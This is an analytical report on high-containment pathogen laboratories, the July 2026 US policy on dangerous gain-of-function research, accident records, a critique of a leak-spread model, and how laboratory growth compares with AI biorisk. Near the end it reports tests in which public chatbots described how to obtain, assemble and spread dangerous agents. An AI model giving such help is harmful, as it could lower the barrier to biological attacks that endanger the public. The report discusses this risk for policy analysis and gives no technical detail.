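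In the long run, the authors want an international system that registers high-consequence laboratories and oversees their riskiest research. Every two years, WHO already inspects the two laboratories that hold the remaining smallpox virus, and it could inspect others similarly or organise reviews by international teams. There was still no comprehensive register in September 2026. RAND also sees WHO as a candidate for this role, but goes further by calling for mandatory reporting of laboratory accidents and for BSL-4 sites to be away from large cities. It acknowledges that moving existing laboratories would be expensive and that remote sites might struggle to recruit staff.

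### United States policy since May 2025

In May 2025, an executive order suspended federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous and called for a permanent policy. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed the order's deadlines. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment, and re-creating an extinct one. The ban applies if the result could seriously harm society and the experiment either is meant to produce such an outcome or has a substantial risk of doing so. If the outcome is only a possibility, an independent body must review the project before an agency can fund it. Previous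 US policy relied more on lists of agents.

The policy could also affect laboratories abroad, because its definition of research includes money to build or renovate BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. It bans funding for research in "countries of concern". Before funding risky research in other countries with inadequate oversight, an agency must assess the threat and the institution's ability to manage it. American money for a new laboratory could therefore depend on the quality of local oversight, which the Global BioLabs scorecard is meant to measure.

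The policy is strict, but it would hardly change the US score for dual-use research because it is a condition of federal funding, not legislation. Its text states that a complete ban would need further legislation. The new review body might add one point, for a total of six out of ten. Lentzos and Koblentz's "gold standard" is a national authority with power over both public and private laboratories. Under the new policy, a company without federal funding could still pay for and carry out work like the horsepox synthesis. Institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, and a working group will consider wider rules.

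Microbiologists object that the ban covers too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, that the broad categories will impede the response to future outbreaks. For example, one of the seven outcomes is making a vaccine less effective against an agent, which could include experiments on how a virus might escape existing vaccines. The policy says reviewers should weigh potential medical benefits but leaves much to their judgement. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

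Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies' guidance and the new review system are in place.

The draft biosafety policy that NIH (2026) published in August would require institutions that receive NIH support to report any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures. The current rules already require immediate notice of exposures at those levels, but their scope is narrower and can exclude an accident with an unmodified virus.

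## What laboratory growth means for pandemic risk, and how the authors weigh it against AI

Lentzos and Koblentz are concerned about the building boom because every additional laboratory is another place where an accident can happen, and every additional person with access to pathogens is another who could steal them. "The more labs and people working with dangerous pathogens, the risks go up," Lentzos told the journal *Science*, a remark also quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Growing number of high-security pathogen labs around world raises concerns* (2023).

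On theft, the authors wrote in their 2022 article with Rodgers that terrorists and criminals have historically preferred to get pathogens from laboratories and culture collections. The authors found no evidence that any such group had successfully acquired one from nature. Markus Binder, who helped design a database of 517 incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, told Koblentz that nobody appeared to have isolated an agent from nature and then produced a significant quantity for an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax.

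If pathogens are hard to get elsewhere, people who already work with them matter more. The authors cite Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. The case shows that an insider can kill people with material from a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about pandemics because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

The authors also think the work itself is getting more dangerous. Lentzos spoke of an "explosion" of high-risk research in The Biologist's *The experiments we're doing today are riskier than they've ever been* (2022). In the article with Rodgers, the authors expected COVID-19 to lead more scientists to build viruses that combine genes from two or more strains. They also expected more expeditions to collect viruses from wild animals, and cited a $125 million American programme, announced in 2021, that was expected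 to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. Counting laboratories doesn't measure the risk from these expeditions, because a researcher who catches a virus in a bat cave is outside any containment system.

If every BSL-4 laboratory had the same small chance of a leak each year, opening the 18 unfinished ones would raise the expected number of leaks by 35%, because the number of operating laboratories would rise from 51 to 69. This calculation doesn't establish whether the existing risk is serious or negligible. The laboratories are also unlikely to be equally risky, since a new one may have better equipment than an old one, or may be in a country with few safety laws.

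A new BSL-4 laboratory could reduce risk if it takes over samples that staff would otherwise handle at a lower level. Defenders of these laboratories also say that countries need them to diagnose infections and develop vaccines. Lentzos and Koblentz accept much of this. At the project's launch, Lentzos called work on pathogens important for public health and disease prevention, according to Popular Science. The 2022 article credits decades of coronavirus research with helping to produce COVID-19 vaccines and treatments in record time. The project has no estimate of how many outbreaks laboratories prevent or shorten, so it cannot show whether an additional laboratory does more harm than good.

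### Accident records

Global BioLabs records where laboratories are, how big they are and who owns them, but not how often they have accidents. Individual cases show what can go wrong, but calculating an accident rate would require a count of accidents and a measure of how much work the laboratories did, such as the total years worked by their staff.

Popular Science reported in 2021 that most of the high-risk incidents at BSL-4 laboratories involved shipments. Staff sent samples of viruses such as Ebola and Marburg to less secure laboratories without fully inactivating them. Airlocks and air filters cannot prevent this failure, because the laboratory itself ships the samples out.

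*Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, by Tieman, Oliboni and Campos, gives two examples of laboratory escapes. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease spread from the Pirbright site in England, which the paper describes as a BSL-4 laboratory. The virus attacks livestock and poses little danger to people. In 1995, an outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis involved a virus identical to a laboratory strain from 1963.

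These were all known pathogens. Popular Science found no record of a new one coming out of a laboratory, which is some reassurance about the worst scenarios. But such records depend on laboratories reporting incidents, and six of the 27 countries on King's College London's scorecard do not require them to: Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon, India, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Unless these countries change their rules, more than a third of the unfinished BSL-4 laboratories will open without a legal requirement to report accidents.

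The project's lists also leave out most of the places where accidents could happen, as Lentzos conceded at the launch. By Muluneh and colleagues' count, there are roughly 69 BSL-3 laboratories for every operating BSL-4 laboratory on the project's list. An average BSL-3 laboratory would have to be about 69 times safer than an average BSL-4 laboratory for the two groups to cause the same number of serious accidents. It may well be, since many BSL-3 laboratories only diagnose tuberculosis and similar diseases, but the project has no data to test this.

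### A model of where leaks could spread

Tieman and colleagues used the project's data to estimate which countries contribute most to the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory leak. Their model links 195 countries in a network and moves people between them according to travel data from 2011 to 2016. Within each country, people are susceptible, infected or "removed" (recovered or dead). Each run starts with 1,000 infected people in one country and lasts 30 days.

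The researchers then weight each run by how likely a leak is to start in that country. They give each country *c* a leak potential

r_c = b_c × (total floor area of its BSL-3+ and BSL-4 laboratories),

where b_c comes from the Global BioLabs scorecard. Dividing r_c by the sum for all countries gives the probability that a leak started in country *c*, assuming that one has started a pandemic somewhere.

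India accounts for 30% of the resulting infections by day 30, the United States for 11% and China for 6%. India has only five of the laboratories in the model, but its score is poor and an outbreak there can reach a very large population. Singapore comes fourth, although its laboratories rank only 14th for leak potential. Tieman and colleagues attribute the difference to Singapore's place in the travel network.

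The printed formula appears to use the scorecard backwards. Higher scores mean more safety laws, so multiplying by the score would make Canada's laboratories the most dangerous per square metre. The researchers must have reversed the score in their calculations, because they give values of 0.92 for Gabon and 0.77 for India, which are 1 − 4/48 and 1 − 11/48. They also describe Belarus as having the fifth-highest score, which is true only on the reversed scale and among countries with operating BSL-4 laboratories. The error therefore seems to be in the description of the method, not in the results.

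The reversed score has its own problems. A country with all 48 points would have a leak risk of zero, however many laboratories it had. The score also leaves out compliance, and it includes ten points for oversight of dual-use research, which has little to do with leaks. Removing those ten points would cut b_c from 0.125 to 0.03 for the United States and from 0.31 to 0.13 for China, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 for India, so India's share of the risk would probably be even larger.

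The model assumes that risk grows in proportion to floor area, because a larger laboratory can hold more experiments and more equipment that might fail. Tieman and colleagues acknowledge that large laboratories may be able to afford better safety systems, which would lower the risk per square metre. The project also had no floor area for many laboratories, so the researchers estimated it using the geometric mean for BSL-4 laboratories, even for laboratories at BSL-3+.

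The simulated disease spreads extremely fast, with infections doubling about every 21 hours early in an outbreak. The researchers chose a transmission rate of 1 per day and a removal rate of 0.223 per day, which they took from a study of COVID-19. In the run that starts in China, the United States has about five million cumulative infections by day 30. Confirmed COVID-19 cases took around 150 days to reach that number.

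Tieman and colleagues defend this result by citing an estimate that the United States had reached five million infections, including unreported ones, by April 4, 2020, about a month after its 50th recorded case. But that month begins when the virus was already spreading in the United States, whereas the model's 30 days begin in China. The speed matters because it lets the epidemic spread through the largest countries within the 30 days. When the researchers tried other disease parameters, 24 of the 30 highest-ranked countries stayed in the top 30, although their order changed considerably. However, cases of the alternative disease double about every six hours, so the test does not show whether the ranking would hold for a slower one.

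The paper also models natural outbreaks, which start mostly in Central Africa and then move to the same large, well-connected countries. It does not show whether leaks or natural outbreaks are the greater danger, because each half of the model assumes that a pandemic has already begun and estimates only where it started. Tieman and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores. In their introduction, they call laboratories "arguably of higher concern" than natural emergence, but the model does not test that claim. Its most useful result is that better biosafety in India could reduce the risk for many other countries.

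### What Lentzos and Koblentz have said about AI

In their 2022 article with Rodgers, the two authors mentioned AI only in a list, writing that policies on dual-use research do not sufficiently account for the use of machine learning, AI, data analytics and nanotechnology in the life sciences. None of the 41 metrics or eight headline recommendations in the March 2023 Global BioLabs report was about AI. The public debate about chatbots and biological weapons was just beginning then, so the omission is weak evidence of the authors' priorities.

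Lentzos had already co-authored a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* showing that AI software for drug discovery could also propose molecules suitable for chemical weapons. In *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, Sundaram calls it one of the earliest papers to warn about AI in biotechnology, but notes that plenty of toxins are already well known and that the software did not address practical matters such as stability. The paper has no direct bearing on pandemics because chemical agents do not spread from person to person.

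Lentzos's fullest statement on AI and biology is an article from September 2024 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, written with Jez Littlewood, Hailey Wingo and Alberto Muti. The Argentine defence university UNDEF republished it as *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales*. The four authors thought that AI "in its current configurations" was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. They gave several reasons:

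- Chatbots might help non-experts find dangerous knowledge, but a person with above-average search skills could already find much, if not all, of it online.
- The models made mistakes. British intelligence experts had compared their abilities in 2023 to those of an extremely junior analyst.
- Living organisms behave unpredictably, so a weapons developer needs practical skill from long trial and error. The authors considered this a greater barrier than obtaining the materials.
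- States and terrorists had rarely succeeded with biological weapons, even after earlier advances such as genetic engineering.

They did expect AI to pose new challenges as it matured, and they wanted governments, independent experts or a scientific body within the Biological Weapons Convention to assess it in a structured way. They also warned that debates about AI "risk an overly narrow threat focus that loses sight of other risks". This warning comes closest to comparing AI with the spread of high-containment laboratories, which the article does not mention.

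Koblentz's view of AI is harder to establish. He did not write the 2024 article, so it cannot be taken to represent both project leaders' views, and his April 2023 testimony concentrated on laboratories and their oversight. Neither author is known to have ranked AI against laboratory growth, and their work on laboratories does not imply that they consider AI the smaller threat.

### How the 2024 assessment has aged

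Other experts reached similar conclusions at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that uses Lentzos and colleagues' definition of biorisk, found that existing AI models did not pose an immediate risk. In March 2025, the US National Academies judged that AI tools could help design toxins and other biomolecules, but could not modify or create pathogens to specification. According to Sundaram, the Academies also concluded that better digital tools do not necessarily make the physical work easier.

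AI companies have since replaced the models behind those judgements several times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that a participant at an expert meeting in June 2025 observed that the research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. Models can change a lot in that time. In Anthropic's studies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave people with PhDs little help on biological tasks, but with Claude Opus 4.5 they came close to a threshold that the company had set in advance as critical. By December 2026, Anthropic had released considerably stronger models.

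The comparison with a junior analyst is therefore out of date, and the claim that chatbots add little to an internet search probably is too. In April 2026, the *New York Times* examined conversations in which scientists had tested publicly available models. The models described how to obtain, assemble and spread dangerous agents, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Experts told the *Times* that a major attack remained unlikely, but that AI could lower the barrier for people with scientific training.

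The argument about practical skill has held up better, because making a weapon takes more than written instructions. But it may not hold indefinitely, since, as Sundaram points out, interactive AI instruction and laboratory automation could both reduce the need for hands-on experience. The experts' point about scientific training also connects AI to the authors' concern about insiders. As the laboratory workforce grows, more people will have the skills to use AI help to make a weapon, although very few of them would want to.

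### Whether AI should take priority

Those who want AI to take priority point out that it could give dangerous capabilities to far more people than any laboratory employs. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and adds that such warnings rest on limited evidence. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS also expects AI to make the barriers to bioterrorism fall faster. AI may help experts as well as novices. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought that specialised biological design tools could "raise the ceiling" on what sophisticated actors can do.

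Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated the annual probability of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with advances in AI, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons Risk*. That is a change from about once in 330 years to once in 67. There is no matching forecast for the effect of building more laboratories. Tieman and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's broader estimate of a 1 in 30 chance per century of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens, but that figure does not separate laboratory accidents from attacks, or attacks with AI from those without it.

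Some institutions have already made AI a higher priority. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI as the sixteenth item on its list of technology priorities for the United States, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*. The commission wants to use AI for disease surveillance and vaccine development, and also to guard against its misuse.

Researchers at CSET reply that focusing only on AI could distract from existing gaps in biosecurity. They argue that people can already cause biological harm without AI, and that an AI-generated design is harmless until someone makes it. Rules for laboratories and suppliers would therefore protect against threats with or without AI. This is a good argument against neglecting laboratories, but it does not show that AI adds little risk. If AI makes more people capable of an attack, the same gaps in the rules become more dangerous.

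The two risks also overlap in legitimate research. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) warns that AI could increase the risk of accidental as well as deliberate release. Scientists who use AI to design or modify a pathogen still have to test the result in a laboratory, and each test adds another chance of an accident.

DNA screening is the measure that most clearly serves both agendas. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting saw it as one of the most practical defences against AI-enabled threats, because it can stop a dangerous design before anyone turns it into physical material. It is also one of the metrics on the Global BioLabs scorecard.
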